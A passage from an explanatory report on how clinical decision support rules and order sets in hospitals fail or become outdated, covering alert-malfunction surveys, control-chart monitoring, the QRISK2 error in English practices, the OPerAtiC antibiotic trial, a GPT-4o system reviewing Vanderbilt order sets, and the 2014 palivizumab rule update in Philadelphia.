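Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software, through a professional mailing list to find out whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 (66%) saw them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed an upgrade of the record software, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six had found any through reports on how alerts were performing. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users.

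The sample is small and was not meant to be representative. Officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to answer, which would make the 93% too high. But they could report only the malfunctions they knew about, and no one could have reported the amiodarone fault before Wright's demonstration. David Bates, who co-wrote the study, thought the true rate was much higher, calling the findings "a tip of the iceberg sort of situation" in Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*.

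In 2018, Wright, Ai and colleagues classified a larger set of 68 cases in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. The cases came from 14 American sites, most of which used commercial record systems. The researchers gathered them from interviews, an online form, alert counts and the comments clinicians typed when overriding alerts.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct design, built wrongly | 14 | A chlamydia screening rule with the wrong minimum age |
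| Wrong design | 11 | A rule for all heparins that left out one type |
| New code or term missing from the rule | 10 | A new brand of a seizure drug that did not trigger the reminder for blood tests |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import tool that scrambled diagnosis codes |
| Error in moving rules between computer systems | 7 | An unfinished rule that went live along with finished ones |
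| Unexpected kind of value | 6 | Weights that changed from pounds to kilograms |
| Other | 10 | A flu vaccine reminder that nobody switched on because the person responsible was on leave |

The taxonomy also sorts malfunctions by when they started, what they did and how someone found them. In 37 of the 68 cases the rule had never worked properly, and in 31 it broke later. In 33 cases alerts appeared when they should not have, and in 18 they failed to appear. In 14 cases the alert came at the right time but showed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action, and in three it slowed the record system down.

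Users reported 37 of the malfunctions, and the team found that users were much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one. The 18 cases of missing alerts are therefore probably an undercount.

### Counting alerts to find failures

A hospital can look for missing alerts by counting how often each one appears. At one hospital described in the taxonomy, an outside service checked whether orders for scans were appropriate. A fault in the connection blocked its replies for four days, and no clinician complained. An automated monitor detected the problem because the number of alerts had dropped from more than 1,000 a day to zero.

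Such a monitor needs an expected count, usually taken from a period when the alert was working, and limits that show how far the count is likely to vary by chance. If alerts occur independently, the standard deviation of the count is about the square root of its average, so an alert that appears 100 times a week on average has a standard deviation of about 10. Control limits usually lie three standard deviations below and above the average, in this case at 70 and 130.

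These limits catch a sudden drop quickly but can miss a slow decline for months. Control charts therefore often include a second test, which flags eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. The table shows two invented alerts that each fired an average of 100 times a week at first. One stops firing for half its patients in week 5, when a drug code changes. The other fires about two fewer times each week than the week before, as patients with an old code stop treatment.

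| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop | 98 | 104 | 95 | 108 | 52 | 47 | 55 | 49 | 51 | 46 |
| Slow decline | 107 | 91 | 98 | 85 | 96 | 83 | 94 | 77 | 88 | 82 |

The sudden drop crosses the lower limit in week 5. The slow decline stays within the limits for all ten weeks, but in week 9 the count is below 100 for the eighth week in a row. By then it is nearly a fifth below its usual level. The test works only if the hospital keeps the original average. If the hospital recalculates the average from recent weeks to allow for growth in patient numbers, the expected count falls along with the actual count.

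More sensitive tests also produce more false alarms. A working alert will by chance have eight weekly counts in a row on one side of its average about once every five years. A hospital with 226 alerts would get about 45 such false alarms a year.

### The Oregon study

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues tried this kind of monitoring at Oregon Health and Science University in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017). They examined up to five years of counts for 226 rules, a total of 8,300 alert-months (one alert in use for one month). Steven Kassakian inspected a chart for each rule and picked out 21 that looked abnormal. The team then searched the editing records and questioned the analysts, pharmacists and clinicians involved.

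Four of the 21 were malfunctions that neither staff nor users had noticed. Eight had a legitimate explanation. The team could not classify the other nine, partly because the hospital's software overwrote the old version of a rule whenever someone edited it, and some of the changes were three to five years old.

One of the alerts that malfunctioned directed doctors ordering enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to the proper order set. It worked only if they picked a dummy entry for the drug. During routine maintenance in 2015, the pharmacy replaced the dummy entry with the real drug, and the alert went from appearing 60 to 100 times a month to fewer than 10. Another alert, a reminder to give patients their flu vaccine before they went home, stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave.

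A third alert prompted staff at a blood cancer clinic to record patients' height, which they need to calculate chemotherapy doses. It stopped when the hospital retired the clinic's department entry in the software, which can happen without any visible change in the clinic. The remaining malfunction followed an edit that let more drugs satisfy a rule about antiplatelet drugs. The edit should have reduced the number of alerts, but the number at least doubled, and nobody could explain why.

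Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months is about 1.2 a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. If all nine unclassified cases were also malfunctions, the rate would be 3.8 a year. Both figures leave out any failure that did not visibly change the count.

The team also tested whether control charts could replace Kassakian's inspection. Only 154 of the 226 rules had counts stable enough for the method. Of these, he had found 19 suspicious, and the charts flagged 18 of them, a sensitivity of 95%. But the charts also flagged 44 rules that had looked normal to him, so he had found just 29% of the flagged rules suspicious (the positive predictive value).

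These figures measure how well the charts matched one expert's judgment, which is easier than finding real faults. At most four of the 62 flagged rules were confirmed malfunctions, so a hospital would have had to investigate at least 15 rules for each confirmed malfunction. The team did not have the resources to investigate the other 44, so some of them may have been faulty too.

### Catching slow declines, and catching them in time

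Other statistical methods may do better on slow declines. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six methods on four Brigham alerts with known faults. Five detected the lead-screening failure and a fault in a pneumococcal vaccine alert. The sixth, which tests for shifts in the median, detected the amiodarone decline, so a hospital may need more than one method. Because all four alerts were faulty, the test provides little evidence of how many false alarms the methods would raise across a whole library of working alerts.

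A change is also harder to spot as it happens than on a chart years later. *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, by Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, presents a method designed for daily use. The method removes the weekly pattern from alert counts, then checks whether the average has shifted within the last 14 days. On 22 known changes in 14 rules, it generally warned earlier than existing methods at the same false-alarm rate. In simulations, its advantage was clear when an alert's count doubled or halved, but not statistically significant when the count rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth.

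If an alert loses only two of its 100 weekly appearances, the change is too small to detect by comparing counts over 14 days. To catch the amiodarone fault, a hospital would also need to compare this month with the same month a year or two earlier. Better still, it could list every rule that uses a drug code before anyone changes the code. Wright and colleagues recommend software that can produce such a list. They also recommend retesting existing rules after upgrades and having someone other than the author test each new rule.

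### Failures that leave the count unchanged

Monitoring how often an alert appears works best when the rule behind it once behaved normally and then changed. In the 2018 taxonomy, 37 of the 68 malfunctions had been present from the start, so there was no normal period for comparison. This monitoring can also miss an alert that has the wrong text but appears as often as it should.

At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of the hospital's roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. Three of the 11, including the isolation alert, had risen sharply. The other eight were steady, and staff overrode them 95% of the time on average. One of the eight prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's problem list rather than on the reason for admission, and nurses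 overrode it 98% of the time. A control chart would have missed this problem because the alert was steady.

The Mayo team found such faults by showing the most overridden alerts to its panel of specialists, who could review many in one meeting. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, similarly recommends looking at clinicians' reasons for overriding, their response times and any later safety problems, rather than a single override rate.

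Monitoring how often an alert appears can also miss an outdated rule. In 2014, NICE, England's guideline body, lowered the ten-year cardiovascular risk above which it recommended cholesterol-lowering statins from 20% to 10%. If a general practice had left its reminder set at 20%, the reminder would have appeared as often as before, well within its control limits, while patients with a risk of 15% got no reminder. If the practice had updated the rule, the count would have jumped and set off an alarm, even though the new rule was correct. Links from the code to the guideline's text would make the outdated rule easier to find.

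### Wrong risk scores in English general practices

In England, the risk score used in these statin decisions was wrong for some patients for up to seven years. Many general practitioners calculate cardiovascular risk with a formula called QRISK2. The company TPP had built it into SystmOne, a record system that about 2,600 practices used. In April 2016, TPP found that the calculator was misreading some patients' records.

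QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of codes for medical conditions, so TPP had to translate one into the other. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that some codes were missing before TPP added the calculator to SystmOne, and that the translation introduced further errors. If the calculator does not recognize the code for a patient's irregular heartbeat, for example, it calculates her score as if she did not have the condition, and the score is too low.

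Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to general practices, that scores dating back to 2009 may have been wrong. The error arose only when the software filled in the form from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right score, as did those who used the online version. A practice could therefore have found the fault by calculating a patient's risk both ways, if the patient had one of the affected codes. Counting scores would not have revealed it, because the calculator produced one for everyone and most of the errors were small.

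The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, learned of the problem on April 26 and wrote to practices on May 11, as Management in Practice reported. TPP then disabled the calculator at the regulator's direction, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. By June 9, TPP had corrected the translation and the MHRA (2016) had announced the fix. The MHRA said that scores could have been too high or too low but that the overall risk to patients was low.

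TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 per practice. A small error mattered mainly when it moved a patient across a treatment threshold. TPP recalculated the scores and gave each practice a list of patients to review. NHS England advised practices to start with patients who were not taking statins, had an original score below 20%, and either had a new score of 20% or more or had a condition for which statins are recommended. The second group was untreated patients whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%, and the third was patients on statins whose score was now below 10%. The last group was patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had risen to 20% or more. The health service also traced patients who had moved to practices with other record systems.

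Because the recalculation used current data, it could not show what each patient's score should have been at the time. A higher score might reflect the old error or several more years of age. Scores were harder to interpret for patients already on statins. A man who had started the drug because of a score of 12% might now score 8%, either because the original score was wrong or because the statin had lowered his cholesterol. NHS England suggested that doctors explain this uncertainty and let such patients choose between staying on the drug and trying a period without it, with the option of a new score each year.

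## Keeping order sets up to date: nine children's hospitals and Vanderbilt

An order set can become outdated even while its software works perfectly. Suppose a children's hospital built one for hernia repair in 2012, with an antibiotic preselected for the 48 hours after surgery. In 2017 the CDC recommended that, when the risk of infection is low, patients get a single preventive dose around the time of the operation. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises surgeons not to continue the drug after closing the incision. The order set would still open, its drug codes would still match, and the pharmacy would still send two days of doses, so counting how often doctors use it would not reveal the problem.

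The extra doses can harm children. Malone, McKay and colleagues (2021), in *A cluster randomized stepped-wedge trial to de-implement unnecessary post-operative antibiotics*, cite studies that found overuse in up to 40% of surgical cases and a sixfold higher risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, an infection that causes severe diarrhoea, in children who received even one additional dose. The overuse had not reduced complications after low-risk operations.

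### The OPerAtiC trial

Malone's team designed the OPerAtiC trial to find out how hospitals could remove such orders. It ran at nine US children's hospitals from November 2020 to October 2023, and the researchers collected data until 2024. Each hospital had an antibiotic stewardship team, which works to prevent misuse of antibiotics and includes at least an infectious disease doctor and a pharmacist.

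At the start, every team attended a short online session on the guidelines, and the researchers asked the teams to update their hospitals' surgical order sets to match. The teams chose which operations and drugs to work on. Later, each team took a course in facilitation, which means helping colleagues change how they work. The researchers randomly assigned the hospitals to three groups that took the course six months apart, a design known as a stepped wedge.

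| Six months starting | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Order sets only | Order sets only | Order sets only |
| May 2021 | With training | Order sets only | Order sets only |
| November 2021 | With training | With training | Order sets only |
| May 2022 to October 2023 | With training | With training | With training |

The staggered start lets researchers compare trained and untrained hospitals in the same months, and so at the same stage of the pandemic. Hospitals are also easier to recruit because all of them eventually get the training.

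McKay, Malone and colleagues (2025) report in *Facilitation as an effective strategy to reduce excessive antibiotic prophylaxis* that the teams attempted 87 changes and completed 66. The median change took five months, and the range was one to 20 months. Hospitals completed about seven changes each on average, but at least one completed none and another completed 17.

Teams started and finished eight of the 66 changes before their training and 33 after it. They started the other 25 before the training and finished them afterwards. Excluding those 25, the rate doubled, from 0.9 changes per hospital per year (eight in nine hospital-years) to 1.8 (33 in 18 hospital-years). The fourfold rise from eight changes to 33 exaggerates the effect of the training, because the hospitals spent twice as long in the trial after it as before.

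Even the doubling may be an overestimate. Group 1 had only six months before its training, so it could not have finished a change that took longer. Comparing all the early months with all the later ones also loses the main advantage of the staggered start. If teams were busier with COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, they would have completed fewer changes then with or without training. The figure of eight is also uncertain, because an earlier count in *Order sets paired with facilitation training to effectively reduce postoperative surgical prophylaxis* (McKay, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) was four.

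Changes that were finished before the training or started after it took a median of two or three months, while those that spanned it took eight months on average. A long change is more likely than a short one to be in progress on any given date, so this difference does not mean that the training slowed or sped up the work.

The report by McKay and colleagues is a preprint, posted before journal publication, and some of its counts are unclear. It uses 76% for three different things. Teams completed 76% of the changes they attempted (66 of 87), and 76% of the completed order sets were revisions of existing sets, not new ones (50 of 66). The abstract also gives 76% as the share of completed order sets that were finished after the training, but that should be 88% (58 of 66).

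The preprint also lists 42 reductions in antibiotics, 34 eliminations and nine switches to another drug, which add up to 85. One order set could include several changes, but the percentages given for these counts don't match a total of 66, so it is unclear how many order sets dropped the antibiotic altogether.

### Effects on children's treatment

Changing an order set helps only if children then get fewer unnecessary antibiotics. *Reducing Inappropriate Post-Operative Antibiotics in Pediatrics* (Newland, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,913 operations before the training with 11,289 after it. Teams could change order sets in both periods, so the comparison measures what the training added.

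The share of children who received antibiotics for more than 24 hours fell from 11% to 10%. In spine surgery, which four hospitals had targeted, it fell from 33% to 26%. Both reductions were statistically significant after the team adjusted for time and hospital. Rates of surgical infection and *C. difficile* did not change significantly, which is some reassurance that stopping antibiotics earlier was safe but does not show that it prevented infections.

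Spine surgery probably accounts for most of the overall improvement. It made up 16% of the operations, so a fall of seven percentage points there would lower the overall rate by about 1.1 points, which is roughly the whole improvement. This estimate is crude because of rounding and changes in the mix of operations. The 24-hour threshold also hides some progress, because a hospital that cut an order from 24 hours of antibiotics to none would look no better on this measure.

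### Getting surgeons to agree

The stewardship teams initially rated order-set changes 4.5 out of 5 for feasibility, yet they completed few before the training. Persuading the surgeons who used the order sets was harder than the small programming job of unticking an antibiotic. *Dissemination of a facilitation strategy to de-implement unnecessary post-operative antibiotics* (Tetteh, Obeng and colleagues, 2025) lists the obstacles as doubts about the evidence, fear of surgical infections, settled habits and weak relationships with the stewardship team.

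Surgeons have some reason for caution, because an infected spine is a disaster that they will see and have to treat, whereas antibiotic resistance develops gradually across a whole population. A pharmacist who removes an antibiotic from the order set without the surgeon's agreement may achieve little, since the surgeon can add it back by hand.

The training therefore focused on working with people rather than on software. In four two-hour video sessions, teams learned to handle conflict, adapt to different communication styles and present evidence to surgeons and department heads. Afterwards, participants named communication, handling conflict and careful presentation of data as the most valuable skills. One said sharing data on antibiotic use with surgeons had helped most. Three of the nine hospitals had not shared such data with surgeons before the trial.

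Teams also accepted partial changes. A surgeon who would not give up postoperative antibiotics might agree to one day instead of two. The researchers encouraged these partial changes because their earlier work suggested that surgeons needed time to adjust. An order set could therefore count as a completed change and still include more antibiotics than the guidelines recommend.

The trial did not measure the time teams spent negotiating separately from the time they spent waiting for programmers, so the evidence that reaching agreement was the main obstacle is indirect. The hospitals had also volunteered, and all employed stewardship staff, so others may find the work harder. Tetteh's team is now testing a single three-hour session that is also open to surgeons, and plans to follow antibiotic use in at least 20 hospitals through 2027.

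### A language model reviews Vanderbilt's order sets

Seven completed changes per hospital in three years is very few compared with the number of order sets in a large hospital. Vanderbilt, which held the Clickbusters contest, has 1,496. Its staff would have to review three every working day to cover them all every two years.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*, tested whether AI could do the first pass. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and did the work that year. Their system has five agents, each of which has its own instructions and task:

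- The content critic reads the order set's title to identify the disease and setting, then checks each order and lists items that look missing, outdated or inappropriate.
- The search agent looks for relevant papers and guidelines in PubMed, a database of medical research, and saves them.
- The retrieval agent searches those papers and a library of about 52 million words, including textbooks, guideline summaries and Vanderbilt's own handbook for trainee doctors. It picks out the five most relevant documents.
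- The medication agent checks each drug's class and whether it is still on the market.
- The summarizer combines the results into a list of suggestions, with scores for confidence and importance.

A manager program selects which agent goes next and passes that agent's output to all the others. The system suggested adding apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, to the order set used after a total knee replacement. Doctors at Vanderbilt were already ordering it separately for these patients, and the team asked for it to be added.

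To develop the system, the researchers took 45 order sets, removed one correct drug from each and added one that did not belong. The system caught 41 of the 45 missing drugs and 38 of the 45 wrong ones, or 88% of the planted errors. But the team had adjusted the agents' instructions using these same order sets, so the result could be too favourable. The figure also doesn't count pointless suggestions, so a system could score 100% even if it made dozens of them and the useful ones were hard to find.

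### Accurate but not useful

Three doctors who also build order sets then rated 96 suggestions for nine heavily used sets that had no planted errors. They rated 54% accurate but only 19% useful, 16% feasible and 12% likely to have a direct impact. None contained invented facts, though 11% were redundant. In a second test, one doctor reviewed 639 suggestions for 62 other order sets and found 122 useful, again 19%.

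A suggestion can be medically accurate but not useful, because it doesn't improve the order set for the people who use it. For example, the system suggested adding baseline blood tests to the admission orders for behavioural health, but the reviewers could not tell whether this fitted the way staff there worked. If patients had already had the tests in the emergency department, the suggestion would lead to duplicate tests. People have also already edited popular order sets several times, so there are fewer real faults left to find.

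The planted errors were easier to find because each altered set included a drug that plainly did not belong and lacked one that did. An outdated order, such as two days of antibiotics after surgery, usually looks reasonable. The researchers did not systematically count the real faults the system missed, so the study can't show how often it would find such an order.

Usefulness is also partly a matter of opinion. In 44 cases, one doctor gave a score of 4 and another gave 2. Of Liu and colleagues' six examples of useful suggestions, five would add a test or a drug and one casts doubt on an existing order. Additions are easier to accept than removals, but an order set that only grows becomes harder to read. OPerAtiC's teams, by contrast, spent most of their effort removing treatment.

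The AI costs 29 to 58 cents per order set, or less than $900 for all 1,496 at Vanderbilt. Having a doctor check its suggestions would cost much more. At about ten suggestions per set, there would be about 15,000 to check, which would take 500 hours at two minutes each.

The team tried to reduce this work by having another copy of GPT-4o rate each suggestion's usefulness. At first its scores barely agreed with the doctor's. Agreement became moderate after the researchers gave it the 96 rated suggestions as examples. A filter based on the new scores removed 29% of the 639 suggestions and kept 92% of the useful ones, losing roughly ten. This raised the share worth acting on only from 19% to about 25%. The researchers fitted the filter to those same 639 suggestions, so it may do less well on new ones.

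Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o and would probably make better suggestions. They would still need information about how each ward works, which medical journals don't contain. Someone would also still have to persuade surgeons to accept a correct suggestion, such as ending antibiotics after spine surgery.

### Who must review order sets, and how often

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit, warns in its *Guidelines for Standard Order Sets* (2010) that poorly maintained order sets can contribute to errors. It recommends reviewing them every two years, though some may need more frequent review. ISMP calls this review "biannual", which usually means twice a year, but the full wording in HealthExec's *ISMP releases Guidelines for Standard Order Sets* says the purpose is to ensure that "no more than two years have lapsed since last approval".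 ISMP also tells hospitals to remove the old version from use and inform staff of significant changes.

A paper from the cancer centre City of Hope, *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support*, repeats "biannual" without explaining that it means at least every two years. A hospital that took it to mean twice a year would do four times as many reviews as ISMP's minimum.

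Federal rules are stricter in some respects. In 2012, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, added requirements for order sets to its conditions for hospitals. Under the agency's guidance *A-0457* (2013), medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve each order set. The hospital must also show that the set is consistent with national, evidence-based guidelines, and must review it regularly.

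A standing order lets staff such as nurses begin a treatment before a doctor orders it for that patient. CMS's guidance accepts an annual review of each standing order as the minimum and expects hospitals to have a process for updating them, according to *Compliance with standing orders protocol rule can be difficult*. The law firm Horty Springer (2019) notes that the term "standing order" is ambiguous and that some electronic order sets may fall outside the rule. A hospital could therefore review its nurses' protocols every year and wait two years between reviews of the order sets that doctors sign.

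According to the earlier model, yearly reviews leave about half as much outdated content as reviews every two years. But if a guideline changes the day after a review, the order set could stay outdated until the next one, so a hospital also needs someone to watch for new guidelines between reviews. Reviews also don't guarantee that order sets get corrected. OPerAtiC's hospitals were still updating order sets to match the CDC's advice more than three years after it was published, even though the federal requirement for consistency with guidelines was already in force.

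The federal SAFER guides (Safety Assurance Factors for EHR Resilience) are checklists that hospitals use to assess the safety of their own record systems. One of the eight guides in the 2025 edition covers electronic ordering and decision support. Hospitals in Medicare's programme for electronic records must confirm each year that they have completed the assessment. They do not have to follow every recommendation, so a hospital can find that its order sets are overdue for review and still meet the requirement.

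### Showing where a rule came from

A reviewer can work faster if the software shows the guideline behind a rule and the date of its last revision. Showing the guideline can also help clinicians. Catho, Centemero and colleagues (2021) found in *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* that doctors at two Swiss hospital systems were more willing to accept antibiotic advice when they could see its basis. The team included a link from the software to the local guideline.

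In the United States, record systems that hospitals use in Medicare's programme need federal certification. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) summarizes a 2024 rule that kept the requirement for decision support to show its citation, developer, source of funding, release date and any revision dates. The rule also added more detailed requirements for predictive tools, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. From January 2025, their makers had to disclose 31 items, including how they tested a tool and how they would maintain it.

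In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs certification, proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria, along with the disclosures required for predictive tools, known as AI "model cards". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

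The final rule of October 2026 is narrower. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven, but it still ends the 31 disclosures and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Most of the changes take effect on December 27, 60 days after publication, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The older requirement for ordinary rules to show their citation and revision dates appears to remain in force, because the model cards concerned only predictive tools, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains.

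Certification applies to the software, not the hospital, so a hospital that writes its own order sets has to keep their citations and dates accurate itself. A revision date can also mislead, because it records when someone last edited the set, not when they last compared it with the guideline. If the hospital corrects a spelling mistake in its hernia order set in 2026, the set will carry a 2026 date and still include two days of antibiotics.

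## Updating one guideline in eleven hours: palivizumab in Philadelphia

For its palivizumab rules, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia recorded which sentence of the guideline each part of a rule came from, which a revision date doesn't show. When the guideline changed in 2014, staff updated the rules with 11 hours of work, as Michel, Utidjian and colleagues (2017) describe in *Rapid Adjustment of Clinical Decision Support in Response to Updated Recommendations*. Michel and colleagues knew of no earlier publication that had measured the work such an update takes.

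The rules were for palivizumab, an antibody that protects against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The virus usually causes cold-like symptoms, but it puts 58,000 to 80,000 American children under five in the hospital each year, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *RSV Overview*. Palivizumab's protection is brief, so children needed monthly injections during the RSV season, which runs roughly from autumn to spring. A vial reportedly cost between $588 and $1,552, and insurers usually paid only for children who met the Academy's latest criteria.

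Those criteria combined how early a child was born, her age when the season started, her heart and lung conditions, and her recent treatment. Finding eligible children by hand was slow and error-prone, so in 2012 the hospital introduced software to do it. *Clinical Decision Support and Palivizumab* (Utidjian, Hogan and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of the software in 20 practices. In the ten that received tools focused on palivizumab, the share of doses that eligible children received rose from 65.5% to 84.7%. In the other ten, which received a broader package for premature babies, it rose from 62.4% to 67.9%. The difference between the groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05), but it suggests that clinicians acted on the software's advice. They might have done the same if the advice had been outdated.

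### Keeping the guideline's words in the code

The hospital had built the rules with GLIDES (Guidelines Into Decision Support), a method from a Yale-based project that received $6.2 million between 2008 and 2012, according to AHRQ's *Guidelines Into Decision Support (GLIDES)*. Healthcare Innovation's *Translating Clinical Guidelines into Decision Support Rules* (2013) reports on a talk in which Richard Shiffman, one of the Yale researchers, explained why the method was needed. In one study, developers had encoded the same immunization guidelines in different systems, and the systems gave very different recommendations for the same patient.

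In GLIDES, someone first marks up each recommendation, labelling its conditions and action and noting the page and paragraph it came from. A programmer then translates the marked-up text into rules line by line. The programmer keeps the guideline's words in the code as comments, which can be searched but don't affect how the program runs. Here is a simplified version of one recommendation from the Academy's 2009 statement.

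| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Guideline text | Babies born between 29 weeks and 31 weeks 6 days, and under 6 months old when the season starts, can have five doses |
| Marked-up text | Conditions: weeks of gestation, age at start of season. Action: five monthly doses. Source: page and paragraph |
| Rule | IF gestation is 203 to 223 days AND age at start of season is under 6 months, THEN eligible for five doses |

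The rules ran outside the electronic health record. When a clinician opened a child's chart, the record system sent a message to the rules software, which returned any relevant advice. The programmers kept every earlier version of the code, whereas the software at the hospital in Oregon overwrote old rules.

### What the Academy changed

The American Academy of Pediatrics first issued guidance on palivizumab in 1998 (Caserta, O'Leary et al., *Palivizumab Prophylaxis in Infants and Young Children at Increased Risk of Hospitalization*). It had updated that guidance four times (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2014) before it published another revision in August 2014, three months before the next RSV season. The revision made clinically important changes to seven of the 15 recommendations in the 2009 statement.

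The most visible change was that premature babies born at 29 weeks or later no longer qualified unless they had another condition, such as serious heart disease. For a girl born at 30 weeks who was four months old in November and had a healthy heart and lungs, the old rule would recommend five monthly injections, while the new advice was to give none. The Academy also narrowed the criteria for heart and lung disease and added children under two with severely weakened immune systems. If a child was hospitalized with RSV despite the injections, doctors were now to stop them for the season instead of continuing.

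Staff ran the old and new criteria on the same patient records. The old criteria selected 352 children and the new ones selected 269, with 267 children qualifying under both. Without an update, the software would have recommended palivizumab for 85 children who no longer qualified, or 24% of those it selected, and missed two who now did.

Only 11 of the 85 lost eligibility because of the new limit for premature babies. The other 74 had heart or lung conditions that no longer met the criteria. A hospital that had read the headlines and changed only the limit on weeks of gestation would have left 87% of these errors in place. (The count covers only children born before the season began, so more premature babies may have lost eligibility during the winter.)

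If each of the 85 had received five doses of one vial, the drug would have cost about $250,000 to $660,000. Insurers would probably have refused many of these requests, leaving nurses and doctors with wasted paperwork and less reason to trust the software. The medical harm might have been small, since the old rule would mainly have led to treating too many children. Michel and colleagues cite studies in which the narrower criteria saved money without significantly affecting RSV hospitalizations, though they note that the revision was controversial.

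The hospital also sent clinicians a list of the children who had lost eligibility and clearly labelled them as not eligible. The list helped clinicians learn the new criteria and gave them time to ask an insurer for an exception.

One change, to the criterion for chronic lung disease, was easy to miss because the 2009 and 2014 statements both look back six months and count steroids, diuretics and oxygen as treatment. The 2009 statement set a limit by age, covering children who were under 24 months old at the start of the season and had needed treatment for the disease in the previous six months. The 2014 statement defined the disease more narrowly and set the limit by season, allowing a second season of injections for children who had needed treatment in the six months before that season.

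Suppose a boy with the disease was born in December 2012. His first season was the winter of his birth, and his second began in late 2013. In November 2014 he was 23 months old, still under the old age limit but about to start his third season. If a programmer had updated the definition of the disease but not the age limit, the software would have kept recommending injections for him.

Michel and colleagues think they might have missed this change if they had not compared the two statements side by side. The comparison also guards against leaving in code based on a recommendation that the Academy has dropped, since someone who reads only the new statement has no reason to look for such code.

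### Where the eleven hours went

| Task | Who did it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Match the 2014 recommendations to those of 2009 | Clinical informatician | 2 |
| Update the definitions of the data items | Clinical informatician | 1 |
| Check the interpretation | Subject expert | 2 |
| Edit the rules | Physician-programmer | 1 |
| Test the new rules | Informatician and subject expert | 2 |
| Update and run the database queries | Data analyst | 3 |

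Reading the new statement and agreeing on what it meant took five hours, while editing the rules took one. The programmer searched for the guideline's words, added or changed 24 lines and removed 37, in a single file that had 1,356 lines after the update.

Nobody measured how long the update would have taken without the links from code to text. The team thinks it would probably have had to review all the code. At 300 lines an hour, that review would have taken about four and a half hours, so the links may have saved less than a day on this update. They would save more in a hospital with hundreds of rules written by different authors, where staff must first find out which rules depend on the guideline.

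The database queries had no such links. The hospital needed the queries because the reminders appeared only when a child came in, and a child with no visit due could miss the start of the season. The queries listed these children in advance, using a second copy of the criteria. Updating that copy took 10 edits, 18 insertions and 13 deletions. The three hours spent on the queries included running them as well as updating them, so they can't be compared directly with the one hour spent on the rules. Keeping a second copy also created the risk that a hospital would correct its reminders but still send nurses a list based on the old criteria. Staff in Philadelphia used the query results to check that the two copies agreed.

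Two months into the season, the Academy published a correction to its statement. It appeared only in the journal *Pediatrics*, not in the PubMed database, so the team took some time to notice it. The team had already done its yearly search for new guidance before the season. The correction changed one criterion, and staff easily found the lines to edit, but the 11 hours do not include this work.

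### Could other hospitals do the same?

An earlier study by Sittig and colleagues described 12 days as the "state of the art" for updating decision support, but did not give the number of people, the hours they worked or the size of the change. The 12 days are elapsed time, so they can't be compared directly with the 11 hours of working time in Philadelphia, which four people with other duties could easily spread over 12 days or longer. Michel and colleagues say only that they finished before the season began.

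They estimated this figure from the log of code changes and from what each person recalled. The log would show when someone edited a file but not how long a doctor spent reading the policy statement, so the hours for reading and checking are probably the least certain.

Conditions for the update were unusually good. The same organization wrote both statements with a similar structure, which made them easy to compare. Some of the people who had built the software also updated it, and Shiffman was one of the paper's authors. Federal grants supported the work, and the team warns that software built with temporary funding can end up with no one to maintain it. The 11 hours do not include the months spent developing and testing the original rules. To save time, the team also did not mark up the whole 2014 statement, which could have made another revision slower.

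Agreement was probably also easier to reach in Philadelphia than in the OPerAtiC trial, where hospitals took a median of five months to change an order set and surgeons often had to be persuaded. Philadelphia insurers were likely to enforce the new criteria whatever the hospital's software recommended, so clinicians had little to gain from keeping the old ones.

Many hospitals rely on the rule-writing tools in their record system, which may not let them link a rule to the guideline's text. AHRQ acknowledges that when GLIDES ended, researchers, software vendors and IT professionals had still not adopted a standard way of encoding guidelines.

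### Standards for computable guidelines

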